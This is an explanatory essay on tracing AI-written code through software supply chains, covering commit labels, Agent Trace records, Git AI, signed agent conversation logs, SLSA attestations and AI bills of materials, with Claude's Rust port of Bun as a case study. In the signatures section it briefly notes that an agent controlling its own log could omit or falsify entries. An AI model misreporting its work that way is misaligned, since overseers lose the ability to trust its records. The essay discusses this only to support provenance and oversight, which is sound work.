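# Can AI contributions to software and hardware be traced through the supply chain?

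## What it means to trace an AI contribution through a supply chain

A software supply chain is the sequence of people, tools and third-party components that a program passes through before it reaches its users. A typical product combines its maker's own code with packages that other people wrote, and AI models now write a growing share of both. The provenance of a piece of code, a design or a decision is where it came from and what changed it afterwards. Tracing an AI contribution means recovering the part of that history that involves models and following the result to wherever it ended up.

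### From the editor to the product

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a program that lets a language model edit files and run commands, to fix a fault. The agent changes forty lines in three files. The developer reads them, rewrites five, and saves the result in Git, the most common version control system, which keeps every earlier state of a project. Each saved set of changes is called a commit, and Git stores an author name, a date and a message with it. The name is normally the developer's. Some agents add a commit label, a line in the message such as "Co-authored-by" followed by the name of the tool, while others add nothing. Either way, Git has no field to record which lines came from the model and which the developer rewrote.

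The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commits into the project's main copy. Many projects squash the commits at this point, replacing several small commits with a single one. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts the marks that agents leave on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. It gives squashing as one reason its numbers are too low, because the marks often disappear with the commits that carried them.

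Next, build programs turn the source code into something a computer can run, or bundle it into a package with a version number. Commit messages usually stay in the project's repository. Other projects then list the package as a dependency, a component their own code needs, and their builds fetch it along with its own dependencies. The final product may therefore contain code from projects its maker has never heard of. Chips follow a similar route, from text describing a circuit to logic gates and a physical layout, and a model can contribute to the initial text.

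### Three questions that sound like one

A customer who asks whether a product "contains AI" may want to know which models it uses when it runs, whether they are included in the program or it sends requests to them, or which models produced parts of it. These questions can have different answers. A payroll program that runs no model can still consist largely of generated code, and people can write every line of a chatbot's interface by hand.

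Identifying which models influenced a choice is harder when the choice left no text behind. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they can merge. If the reviewer flags a flaw and an engineer fixes it by hand, a human wrote the fix, but only because a model prompted it. If the reviewer finds nothing and the change goes through, the model has affected a decision without contributing any code. This influence can be substantial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a retrospective analysis in which the company found that such a review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service.

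One change can involve several models in different roles. *From AI Coding Agents to Engineering Provenance and Human Responsibility* (2026) describes a workflow in which one model plans, another writes the code, a third reviews it and a fourth documents it. A person then approves the result, and Git stores that person's name. For such a change, the essay suggests asking which systems took part, what each did and who accepted responsibility, rather than just who wrote it.

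### The Bun rewrite

Bun is a runtime, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a year, in the programming language Zig, and Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he then moved 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had occurred in Bun.

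Sumner used a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The work started with about three hours of conversation on how Zig patterns should map to Rust, which Claude wrote up as a porting guide. After a trial on three files, Claude instances worked through all 1,448. One instance wrote the Rust version of a file, two more looked for faults in it, and a round of fixes followed before the commit. At the peak, about 64 instances ran at once. Sumner watched the output and read a lot of the code himself. When something went wrong, he preferred to change the instructions rather than the code. He merged the port on 14 May 2026, eleven days after the start. It had 6,502 commits, not counting merges, and added 1,009,272 lines.

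"Claude-written" is an accurate label for this Rust code, but it doesn't cover Bun's design or all of its code. Sumner wanted a mechanical translation, so the port kept the architecture that he and his colleagues had built in Zig since 2021. The port excluded Bun's C++ code, which was about a fifth of the total, and Bun also embeds large libraries from other projects, such as the JavaScript engine of Apple's Safari browser. A record listing only Claude as Bun's author would be accurate for most of the new code but misleading about the design.

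Bun's *Single-file executable*, a page of the project's documentation, explains that one build option packs a developer's program, everything it imports and a copy of the Bun runtime into a single file. So a firm whose staff have never used Claude can write an invoicing program, compile it with the current Bun, and sell a file containing machine code compiled from Claude's Rust. No model runs inside that program, but Claude produced a large part of it and influenced more, because a Claude tool has carried out 11 rounds of security review on Bun since the merge.

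Whether a product contains the Rust port depends on which version of Bun it bundles. Bun 1.3.14 was the last release in Zig, so a product that still bundles it does not contain the port. Some products adopted the Rust code before its first stable release on 20 August 2026. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has used it since 17 June, and the database company Prisma launched a public beta of its Compute service on it. The introduction to the release announcement, *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), covers the rewrite in one sentence, without naming a model. A developer who read only the introduction would learn that the language had changed, but not who or what wrote the new code.

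### Recording and inferring

To find out what part a model played in a product, people can use records or inference. A contribution record is data that a tool or person saves during the work to show which person or model produced which lines. Inference means working out the model's part afterwards from the code, the commits or the finished program.

The Bun case needed both. To check Sumner's statement that Claude Code already ran on the new Bun, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison searched the Claude Code program file on his computer for readable text (Willison 2026). He found the version number 1.4.0, which Bun had not yet released as a stable version, and the names of 563 Rust source files. This is convincing evidence that Claude Code contained the new Bun, but it doesn't show whether a model wrote the code, because a Rust file name looks the same whoever wrote the file. The link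 from Bun 1.4 to Claude depends on what the Bun team made public, namely Sumner's account and the project's commits, some of which are labeled in their subject lines as coming out of a review.

Inference can also start from a coding agent's habits. *From AI Coding Agents to Engineering Provenance and Human Responsibility* reports a study by Taher Ghaleb, who trained a classifier to distinguish five agents with high accuracy from their commit messages, pull request structure and code. The essay calls this "forensics, not documentation", which seems right. Records can be missing or false without any sign of it in the code, while inference has an error rate. Ghaleb's classifier also identifies only the agent, which is a product, and not the model it was running. Records can leave out the model too. The words "Claude Code" in a commit message do not identify a model version, and in Bun's case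 the version that did much of the work was not yet available to the public.

### How much code this concerns

Estimates of how much code AI writes range from about a tenth to nearly all of it, mostly because people count different things.

The highest figures come from the companies that build the models. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that the company's internal attribution system can assign to Claude. Anthropic says this system has gaps, and that the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote either. Its leaders have also spoken of 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% by Anthropic's chief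 executive, Dario Amodei, and concluded that it was true for a minority of teams and that the company-wide average for merged lines was about 50%.

EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers approve that code before Google uses it. Claims that AI wrote 100% of the code are usually about one person's work. Fortune (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic as saying that Claude wrote all of the 49 pull requests he had shipped in two days.

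Surveys of the wider industry give lower numbers and rely on developers' own estimates. DX (2026) asks developers at more than 500 organisations how much of their merged code AI wrote, and found about 30% for the first quarter of 2026. EconoTimes reports that the software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 people about 2025 and found an average of 42%, but its question also covered code that AI had "significantly assisted". *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure of 47% from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools.

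Other researchers count traces instead of asking people. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) summarises GitHub's annual report for 2026, which found that more than 40% of September's pull requests began as an agent's draft, compared with 17% in March. This is a share of pull requests, not lines, and GitHub treats it as a minimum because it covers only agents that GitHub can detect. Amplifying, which can use only public traces, found them on 30.1% of October's public pull requests in 32 programming languages, but on only 17.8% of a sample of 1,990 drawn from all public pull requests in late November.

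The November figure deserves some caution because, in Amplifying's weekly series, pull requests from two agents, GitHub's Copilot agent and Google's Jules, fall by 99% or more within four weeks, which looks more like a broken signal than a collapse in use. AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) is even narrower. It covers only agents named as co-authors in one million open-source repositories, and reports that these agents' share of pull requests rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026.

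Counts of AI traces miss work that leaves none. Code from OpenAI's Codex command-line tool carries no public mark, and people commit most of what they write with AI in an editor to Git under their own names. Anthropic's attribution has gaps even though it owns the model, the agent and the repository. A company that buys a finished program has far less information about what AI contributed.

### Why anyone wants to know

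Some organisations want to trace AI contributions so that they can enforce a ban. The Zig project accepts no contributions from language models because its maintainers review newcomers' work to train future contributors, and a model's patch defeats that purpose. Willison reports that the Bun team therefore had no plans to offer Zig an improvement to its compiler, though a Zig developer said the project would also have declined the patch on technical grounds. The US government's 2026 ban on Claude in defence contracts raises the same problem with much more at stake. Others want to be able to recall faulty work. Claude's port left a temporary constant in Bun that cut the number of long file names it could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects ran into the limit. Sumner lists this among 19 known regressions, all since fixed, but a fix helps only those who know that their product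 contains the affected version. Tracing can also matter for licensing. The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that generated material is protected only where a person determined enough of its expression, and that prompts alone are not enough, so a company that wants to license its code or defend it in court may have to show what its staff contributed. Finally, when software does harm, it is easier to decide who is responsible if there is evidence of who or what did the work and who approved it.

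There are four main proposals for meeting these needs. The most direct is to have development tools save a contribution record for every change as they make it. The second is to add AI models to the bill of materials, the machine-readable list of components that can accompany a product. The third, which some researchers prefer, is to embed a watermark in the code itself, a statistical or structural pattern that a detector can recognise later. The fourth is to test the product and hold the person who signed for it accountable, without identifying the model.

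## The case for recording each contribution as it is made

When a coding agent edits a file, its software has the information a later investigator would want, namely which model produced the new text and which file and lines it changed. Saving this information takes a few lines of text. Advocates of contribution records therefore argue that tools should save it immediately, so that nobody has to guess later. Git AI is an open-source extension to Git that keeps such records, and its developers call detecting AI code an "anti-pattern", programmers' slang for a popular but bad solution.

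Several groups want each contribution recorded as it is made, for different reasons. Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, proposed a common format in *Agent Trace* (2026) so that any tool can read another's records. According to Morph's *Agent Trace*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, backed the format because it expects the reasoning behind code to become scarcer than the code itself. The TODO Group, a network of the offices that manage open-source software inside companies, is more concerned with audits. In its example, an agent fixes a real bug, the automatic tests pass and a maintainer merges the change. Months later an auditor asks which model took part, what instructions it had and who reviewed the result, but Git and the test logs don't contain the full answer. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) proposed a format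 for signed logs of agents' work to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. They point to 11 regulatory and security frameworks that call for some kind of logging.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep these records. Git AI lists as its first use measuring the return on coding agents, by checking how much of their code survives review and stays in the product. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had hired Git AI's founders to help show the value of its coding agent, Codex. A record that managers use every week is more likely to stay accurate than one used only for audits. However, Git AI was built to cover every vendor's agents and now belongs to one vendor, OpenAI.

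### Commit labels

The simplest contribution record is a commit label such as "Co-authored-by". According to *Git*, a programmer's page of notes, the label goes at the bottom of the commit message after a blank line, and GitHub reads it and lists both authors. Some projects prefer other wording, such as the Linux kernel, which has a rule for an "Assisted-by" line. Labels need no new software, and because they are part of the commit, everyone who copies the repository gets them.

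However, a label applies to the whole commit, so it can't separate the model's lines from the developer's. Many commits made with AI also have no label. Labels are easy to fake, too. The blog post *co authored by is a lie* describes using labels to connect each commit to a task and to the agent session that did the work, but says all of them can be forged because anyone can type plain text.

### An Agent Trace record

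Agent Trace records individual lines. Cursor published version 0.1.0 in January 2026 as a request for comments. Its main example describes 26 lines that a Claude model wrote in a file called parser.ts:

| Field | What it holds | Value in the example | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | The saved state of the project to which the line numbers refer | A Git commit identifier | No |
| File | The path to the file within the project | src/utils/parser.ts | Yes |
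| Line range | The first and last line | 42 to 67 | Yes |
| Contributor type | human, ai, mixed or unknown | ai | No |
| Model identifier | The provider and the model's name | anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | No |
| Conversation link | An address where the conversation can be looked up | A page on Cursor's servers | No |
| Content hash | A short code computed from the text of the range | murmur3:9f2e8a1b | No |

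Each record also needs a version number, its own identifier and a timestamp, and it can include the name of the tool that wrote it. "Mixed" covers model output that a person edited and human code that a model edited, while "unknown" is for code whose origin nobody can determine. A tool can set the contributor once for a whole conversation and override it for a single range, for instance when one agent hands over to another.

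The model identifier gives the exact version, which labels such as "Claude Code" leave out. The conversation link leads to the prompts for as long as the company hosting them keeps the page. Identical text always produces the same content hash, so a tool can use the hash to search for a block that has moved within the file or to another file. The example uses MurmurHash3, which is fast but doesn't protect against forgery, since someone can deliberately write different text with the same hash.

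The last column matters most for tracing. Cursor's smallest valid example records that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, but not which model or commit was involved. The schema, the formal definition that programs can check records against, would even accept a record that leaves out the contributor. A supplier could therefore promise records that conform to Agent Trace and deliver ones that don't identify any model. The schema also shows signs of haste. It allows only two-part version numbers such as 1.0, so a strict checker would reject Cursor's own examples, which all use 0.1.0.

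### From a line to its model

To find out who wrote a line, a tool goes through three steps:

1. It runs "blame", a standard version control command that finds the commit that last changed the line.
2. It looks up the Agent Trace record for that commit and file.
3. It finds the range in the record that contains the line, and reads off the contributor and the model.

The line numbers in a record are those of the recorded commit. If someone has since added ten lines at the top of the file, today's line 55 was line 45 when the model wrote it. The tool has to search the record for line 45, and Git's blame command can supply that number.

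Suppose Claude writes lines 42 to 67, as in Cursor's example, and the developer saves them as commit A. The next day she rewrites lines 50 to 54 by hand and saves commit B. Blame returns commit A for line 45, and A's record lists Claude as the author, but for line 52 it returns commit B. If her editor saved a record for B, that record might list the five lines as human or mixed. If the editor saved no record, the lookup fails, and the tool can't distinguish a line written by a person from one whose record is missing. Someone would have to repeat the search from the commit before B to learn that a model wrote the earlier version of line 52.

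The project then squashes A and B into a new commit, C, when it merges them. Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents and history, so C gets a new one. Blame now returns C for all 26 lines, and no record mentions C. The record for A may still exist, but the lookup no longer leads to it. Searching for the content hash also fails, because the tool computed the hash over all 26 lines and five of them have changed. If the developer hadn't edited the code, that search would have found the record.

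The timing of her edit matters too. If she had edited the five lines before the first commit, a tool that detected the edit could have saved three ranges, with "ai" for lines 42 to 49 and 55 to 67 and "mixed" for the lines between them. Each range could have its own hash, and all three hashes would still match after the squash. A tool that saved its record when the model finished, and missed the later edit, would attribute all 26 lines to Claude.

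### What the specification leaves open

Cursor deliberately lets tools keep the records anywhere, such as in local files or a database, so a customer who receives the source code may not receive the records. Cursor expects developers to try different ways of handling merges and rebases, and their solutions may shape later versions of the format. A rebase replays commits on top of a newer version of the project. Jujutsu, a newer version control system, avoids part of the problem because its change identifiers stay the same when a developer amends or rebases a commit. If an agent writes a script that generates code, Cursor wants tools to credit the agent, and it suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs. The format doesn't cover copyright, training data or code quality.

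The schema also has no field for a signature. Anyone who can edit a record can replace one model's name with another, and nothing in the format would reveal the change.

In April, the software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reported early support for Agent Trace from the coding agents Cline and OpenCode, and listed Git AI as an implementation. It advised teams to assess such tools but did not call them standard practice.

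Git AI is a tool that can handle rewritten history. Each time an agent edits a file, it logs the changed lines, the agent, the model and the prompt. It records lines that the developer edits between the agent's turns as human. When she commits, Git AI gathers the log into a Git note, which is text that Git stores beside a commit without altering it. Each note belongs to a particular commit, so a squash would normally leave it behind. Git AI merges the notes from A and B and attaches the result to C, usually within a tenth of a second. In the example, C's note should list lines 42 to 49 and 55 to 67 as the model's.

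According to the announcement of Git AI 1.0, after a rebase the program goes through the new commits in order and matches their contents to the old attributions, even where a developer adjusted the code to resolve a conflict. In later release notes, Git AI's developers wrote that several teams had seen squashes, rebases and pull requests from copied repositories lose notes or credit the wrong author. They fixed those cases and added tests, but the documentation still lists a few Git commands that the program doesn't handle, including the one for moving files. The case for recording is still sound, but keeping a record attached to the right lines takes more work than making it.

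### Recording the whole conversation

An Agent Trace record describes the result of a session. Birkholz and colleagues propose recording the session as well, including every message, every command the agent ran and its output, any reasoning the model outputs, and events such as a change in permissions. Their format requires the name of the model and its provider for each session. An optional part lists files and line ranges in almost the same form as Agent Trace, and the whole record can be signed.

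The working copy of the draft *Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026) gives an idea of what agents save today. Birkholz and Heldt based the format on 1,452 sessions in which five coding agents tried to fix security flaws. Logs from four of the agents identified the model, but Cursor's had no model names or timestamps, so the conversion program had to enter "unknown" for the model. A tool can thus fail to save information that it has when it writes the code. Cursor was leaving model identifiers out of these logs a month after it published Agent Trace, which proposed a field for them.

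It can also be hard to recover the lines from a saved conversation. The logs of Claude Code and Google's Gemini agent contain the text that the agent replaced but not its position, so a program has to search the original file for the line numbers. Birkholz and Heldt outlined a method, but no software yet produced this part of the record, and the published draft still says that nobody has checked the method against real sessions.

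Full conversations are also sensitive. Birkholz and colleagues warn that prompts and command outputs can contain passwords, personal data and trade secrets, and they recommend tools that remove them. They also recommend keeping records for at least 12 months. Software often stays in use for much longer, so a company that kept records for only 12 months could delete a conversation while the code from it was still running. The published version of the draft expired on 29 August 2026 under a six-month limit, but a later IETF draft on agent sessions builds on its format.

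### Signatures and the route to the finished product

Agent Trace connects lines of code to models, but a customer usually starts with a finished program. An attestation, which is a digitally signed statement about how a piece of software was made, can connect that program to its source code. The signer uses a private key that nobody else should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

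The in-toto project provides a widely used format for attestations. As Comptech Lab's *Supply-chain security* explains, each attestation has a subject, which identifies a file by a code computed from its contents, a predicate type, which gives the kind of evidence, and a predicate, which contains the evidence itself, such as a list of components, the result of a security scan or a description of the build. Cappos, Moore and colleagues (2023) introduced a related project, SBOMit, because a signed list of components doesn't confirm that its maker followed the right steps. They attach to the list in-toto attestations made during the software's production.

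SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for describing and protecting this process. In its build track, the service that turns the source into a program writes and signs the attestation. Encryption Consulting stresses that the attestation doesn't come from a script the developer controls, which makes it harder for a developer to misreport the build. According to Google (2023), the attestation covers how the resulting file was made and everything that went into it. SLSA's newer source track covers the steps before the build. It grades projects by whether they use version control, preserve their history, enforce their rules for changes and have a second person review each change.

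Many teams never sign anything, because they would have to guard a private key for years. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* explains how Sigstore removes that need. A build job on GitHub proves its identity with a token that GitHub issues to it. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that job and expires within minutes. The job then signs the file. A customer can see which project's build job made the signature, and there is no long-lived key to steal.

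Together, these tools could support the whole chain, with the SLSA attestation connecting the program to commit C and a line-level record connecting the lines in C to Claude. SLSA alone doesn't provide the second link. The TODO Group notes that existing frameworks may not record whether a model took part, or which one. The makers of *agentdiff*, a tool that signs line-by-line records of AI contributions, likewise say that SLSA covers the build and their tool covers authorship.

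Signing also makes rewritten history harder to handle. A signature on the record for commit A stays valid after the squash, but commit A is no longer part of the project's main history. Someone has to write and sign a new record for C, and a customer then has to trust both the program that made the old records and the one that merged them.

Even a complete set of signatures can't guarantee that a record is true, because a valid signature proves only who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. Birkholz and colleagues give this warning in their draft, and add that nobody can detect changes made before signing and that an agent in control of its own log can omit or falsify entries. Their format therefore names the recording program separately from the agent, so that a reader can judge whether to trust that program. Their presentation slides for the IETF made a stronger claim,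 promising cryptographic proof that recorded and actual behaviour match.

A record can be false even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose a developer copies a function from a chatbot in her browser and pastes it into her editor. A tool that treats every edit outside an agent's turn as human will wrongly record the function as hers, and that record will still have a valid signature.

### OpenFab

OpenFab is an experimental open-source project that applies signed records to the whole process of writing code with AI. Its developers demonstrated it to a TODO Group working group on 30 June 2026. A user describes the change they want in ordinary language, and OpenFab turns the request into a specification with criteria that a program can check. It then writes or modifies the code and runs the checks. If they pass, it produces a signed attestation using in-toto, SLSA and Sigstore.

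People still have to approve the result. A project can require a set number of approvals from a list of reviewers, and the agent can't merge its own work. The approvals become part of the evidence. OpenFab also keeps the agent's standing instructions in a file under version control, so a reviewer can see which instructions the agent had when it did the work. The attestations stay with the repository, so a customer can check them offline or after the project has moved to another hosting site.

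The TODO Group points out that running the same prompt again may produce different code, so an auditor can't confirm a record by repeating the work. She can still check whether the file has changed, which tests ran and who approved it. OpenFab is well placed to record these things because the work passes through it from start to finish, but this also means a team has to change how it works. The TODO Group presents OpenFab as one example, without recommending it or reporting any measurements of its cost or accuracy.

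### Tracybot

*Tracybot* (Khval, Albu and colleagues, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Gothenburg, presents a lighter approach, a tool that links code to the prompts that produced it. The team also asked developers what they thought of it. A plugin for the agent OpenCode saves a hidden snapshot of the project immediately before and after each change the agent makes, and the difference between the two is the agent's contribution. When the developer commits, Tracybot adds a Git note that points to the snapshots, and it moves the note if she later rewrites the history. In the editor VS Code, she can click on a highlighted line to see the prompts behind it.

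The students found that the last prompt before a change often contains very little information. A developer may discuss a plan with the agent at length and then simply tell it to go ahead. Tracybot therefore groups the planning prompts with the final instruction.

They also had to decide when an edit changes the author. Tracybot compares the old and new text using BLEU, a machine-translation measure of overlapping word sequences. If the two versions are similar enough, the original author keeps the credit. In the earlier example, Tracybot would still credit the model with a line in which the developer only corrected a typo, but not with one she rewrote completely. Git AI would record both as human, and under Agent Trace a tool could call both "mixed". So three records of the same edit can disagree even though every tool observed it correctly. A rule that depends on the share of AI code would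 therefore have to specify which method to use.

Khval and colleagues presented a first version of Tracybot to a focus group of five practitioners and two students, only one of whom had more than a year's experience. They then surveyed 24 people, mostly students, about an improved version, and about 71% found the interface intuitive. The survey also showed five edits and asked whether Tracybot had credited the right author. More than 83% agreed in four cases, but so many disagreed about the fifth that Khval and colleagues concluded that a fixed similarity threshold is unreliable. Participants also thought that a choice between "human" and "AI" was too simple for code that both had worked on, and preferred to see its history.

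This is modest support for the idea. Survey respondents saw only screenshots, and the students had no time to watch anyone use the tool. They measured whether people agreed with the tool's attributions, not how often it links a line to the right prompt in a large project with a messy history. Their tests of the first version found that squashes and rebases could corrupt the records, and that the snapshots could include sensitive files the developer had told Git to ignore. They changed the design to address both problems.

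Tracybot records only changes that come through its agent plugin, so it misses code that someone copies from a chat window. Of the 24 survey respondents, 22 used chat assistants and 15 used coding agents. Some participants feared that managers would use the prompt histories to monitor staff, which could make developers less open about their use of AI.

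## The case for listing AI models in a bill of materials

Contribution records usually stay with the source code, so customers who buy a finished program may never see them. Many customers do receive a software bill of materials (SBOM), which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines as a nested inventory of the elements that make up software. It is nested because it can also list the components' own components. Each entry normally gives a component's name, version and supplier, an identifier that programs can look up, and its relationship to other components.

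The list is most useful when someone finds a flaw. Security researchers publish known flaws in a catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), along with the products and versions affected. A hospital with an SBOM for each of its programs can search the SBOMs for the faulty version of a library and learn within minutes which programs contain it. Without SBOMs, it has to ask every supplier and wait for replies.

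Supporters of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) want companies to be able to search their products for an AI model, just as a software bill of materials (SBOM) lets them search for a software component. If an attacker has poisoned a model's training data, or the model's licence forbids commercial use, a company needs to know which of its products contain that model. Buyers already ask for SBOMs and have software that reads them, so it's easier to add models to the list than to introduce a new document.

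Some practitioners also want the information itself. For *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten practitioners. One, a lead data scientist, wanted to know any pretrained model's licence, training data, biases and test results. An executive at a healthcare software company told the researchers that tracing algorithms and training sets was "a general mystery across the industry".

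### What SPDX and CycloneDX record

SPDX and CycloneDX, the two widely used SBOM formats, both now cover AI models. Companies often choose SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, for checking licences. CycloneDX, from the security organisation OWASP, is more common for managing vulnerabilities.

SPDX groups its fields into profiles. Version 3.0, released in April 2024, added one profile for AI models and another for datasets. CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component and attaches a model card to it, a structured description of what the model does, how well it does it and where it fails. The main fields correspond fairly closely:

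| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | name, packageVersion | name, version |
| Source | suppliedBy, originatedBy | publisher |
| Kind of model | typeOfModel | architectureFamily, modelArchitecture |
| Training | informationAboutTraining, hyperparameter | approach, datasets |
| Test results | metric | performanceMetrics |
| Known weaknesses | limitation, knownBias | technicalLimitations, fairnessAssessments |
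| Data | A dataset entry with its origin, size, preprocessing and known biases | A separate component of type "data" |

CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives an example entry for a fictional company's text-to-speech model. The entry links to another for the training data, reports a word error rate of 3.2%, and warns that the model works much worse in languages other than English. Under "ancestors", it names the earlier model from which the company built this one.

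Much of this information is optional. The fields for a model's type, training and limitations may all be empty, according to *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*. A supplier could therefore deliver a valid entry with no information about how the model was trained. SPDX's *AI* does require two licence statements for each model, one for the licence its supplier declared and one for the licence the list's author concluded applies.

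This was partly deliberate. The SPDX working group, which started in 2021, wanted a small set of required fields that real projects could fill in. By May 2024 it had held 82 meetings with 92 participants and considered 103 possible fields. Rajbahadur and colleagues say it kept 36, although their totals for the two profiles, 20 and 18, add up to 38. The group required five fields for models and six for datasets.

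Rajbahadur and colleagues then checked whether the fields could hold the information that people need. The fields covered 13 of the 14 items they took from the registration rules in the EU's AI Act, and all 46 requirements they drew from eight earlier studies. At a large software company, a team could use AIBOM fields to answer every question on the internal ethics and legal checklists. However, when the team tried to fill in AIBOMs for other companies' models automatically, it could complete only 40% of the fields, so suppliers still have to provide the rest of the information.

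### How complete the lists are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) measured how much of this information exists for public models. Of the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, they studied the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran OWASP's AIBOM Generator on each one. This tool reads the model's public page and files, fills in a CycloneDX list and scores the list out of 100 for completeness. The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7.

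Even this average overstates how complete the lists were, because the generator gives 20 points for basic fields, such as the list's format and serial number, which every list had. Only 73% of the lists included a licence, 39% named any datasets and 17% described technical limitations. Almost all had a description of the model, but all except 211 of these descriptions were placeholder text.

The generator probably caused some of the gaps. The fields for intended use and ethical considerations were empty in all 97,940 lists, and it's hard to believe that no publisher had written anything on either subject. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the generator extracts text may affect which fields it fills. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what a buyer would get from this tool today than of what publishers have disclosed.

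Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, tried to improve the results by collecting data from the systems where developers build their models. Their tool copies settings and test results directly from MLflow, a program that logs training runs. For descriptive fields, such as a model's limitations, it uses a language model to read the code and documentation. In a trial on eight open-source projects, AIGen filled in 124 fields, and the team rated 59% perfect and 32% good. The copied fields were consistently perfect, but the language model sometimes invented facts or lost track of the context, which can introduce errors into an AIBOM.

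### Signed lists

A complete list can still be false, so *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) has the training platform write the list instead of the model's developer. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and some settings. The platform trains the model, computes a hash of every input and output, and signs the AI bill of materials (AIBOM). Anyone can later check whether a file still matches its hash.

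AIBoMGen's extra work took about 0.4 seconds, for training jobs that lasted between 13 seconds and four minutes. The main drawback is that developers can't run their own code on the platform, because they might use it to falsify the list. The platform accepts only a few approved kinds of job in the TensorFlow framework, which rules out most current work on language models. It also can't detect harmful training data if the files are valid, and the evidence for its security is mainly the team's own analysis of possible attacks.

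In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) proposed also signing the links between components. One signed record connects each set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to the datasets and code that produced it, and another connects the weights to the software that runs the model. If someone later finds a poisoned dataset, a company can follow the links to every model trained on it and every system using those models. An ordinary list of components may not include these links.

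Safronov and colleagues compared TAIBOM with SPDX and CycloneDX on four tasks and favoured their own design on all four, but they did not measure how well any of the three worked. Their account of SPDX also looks out of date, since they write that it treats datasets as ordinary files with no specialised fields, although SPDX 3.0 had introduced its dataset profile the year before. TAIBOM's emphasis on signed links is still useful, but the scheme has no procedure yet for withdrawing a signature when a component is found to be compromised.

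In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested automated AIBOMs in a simulation of the secure environments where researchers analyse sensitive data. Their software recorded the model, its dependencies and its outputs while a cancer-prediction program ran. They report that 98.7% of the results were reproducible and that 96.2% of the software's matches between vulnerabilities and components were correct. This suggests that a program can maintain an AIBOM without much human help, at least in a closed environment where it can observe everything.

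### An SBOM entry for Bun

These studies all cover models that people train, distribute or run. A model that only helped write a program is a different case, as an SBOM for the invoicing program compiled with Bun would show.

A good SBOM for that program would list Bun, with its version number, supplier and licence, and perhaps the JavaScript engine embedded in it. If the version were 1.4.0, a customer who already knew about the rewrite could work out that the program contained code written by Claude. The customer could also check whether the listed version had a known fault, such as the limit on long file names.

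Claude would not appear in the entry. The program doesn't run a model, so its AIBOM would list no models, and a customer could easily conclude that no AI was involved.

The supplier can't solve this by attaching a model card to Bun, because only a component of the machine-learning type may have one, according to the documentation for SBoM, a software library for working with CycloneDX. The supplier could list Claude as a separate component, but this would wrongly imply that the program includes or uses Claude. A hospital searching its software for models that might receive patient data would then get a false alarm.

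The SBOM might not even mention Bun. Safronov and colleagues explain that some tools create SBOMs from the files that declare a program's packages, while others examine the compiled program. Bun adds its runtime when it compiles the program, so a tool that reads only the package files could miss it.

An SBOM still helps trace AI contributions because it can show where a component went. The Bun team's public records connect the Rust code to Claude but don't list the products that now include that code, and a customer needs both kinds of information.

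### Could a bill of materials name the coding model?

Both formats have fields for how a component was made, and a supplier could use them to name a coding model. CycloneDX's "formulation" section describes the steps, tools and inputs that went into a component. A supplier could name Claude there as something used to produce Bun, without listing it as part of the finished program. The text-to-speech example includes a link of this type to a document about how the fictional company's base model was made.

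SPDX describes its build profile as helping to express how software is generated and transformed, but the profile is meant for the build stage, and a coding model is usually used before then. SPDX does, however, let a supplier link a component to a tool used to produce it. SPDX (2024) also covers portions of files, called snippets, so a supplier could in principle describe lines 42 to 67 of a file and link them to a model, much as Agent Trace does.

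There is little sign that anyone uses these fields to name coding models. The generators that researchers tested in 2026 collect information about the AI models in a system, but not about the model that wrote the system's code. Suppliers also have no agreed way to record that model. If one named Claude as a tool, another as an input and a third in a comment, a customer's search would probably miss some of these entries. Suppliers need a shared convention for the existing fields more than they need new ones, and tools would then have to fill in those fields from contribution records.

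### When one model's name hides another

Developers often build a new model by training an existing one further, so even a correct model name may not show which earlier models it came from. This chain of earlier models is called model lineage. It matters to a customer who wants to avoid a certain developer's models, or whose licence for the original model limits what they can do with later versions.

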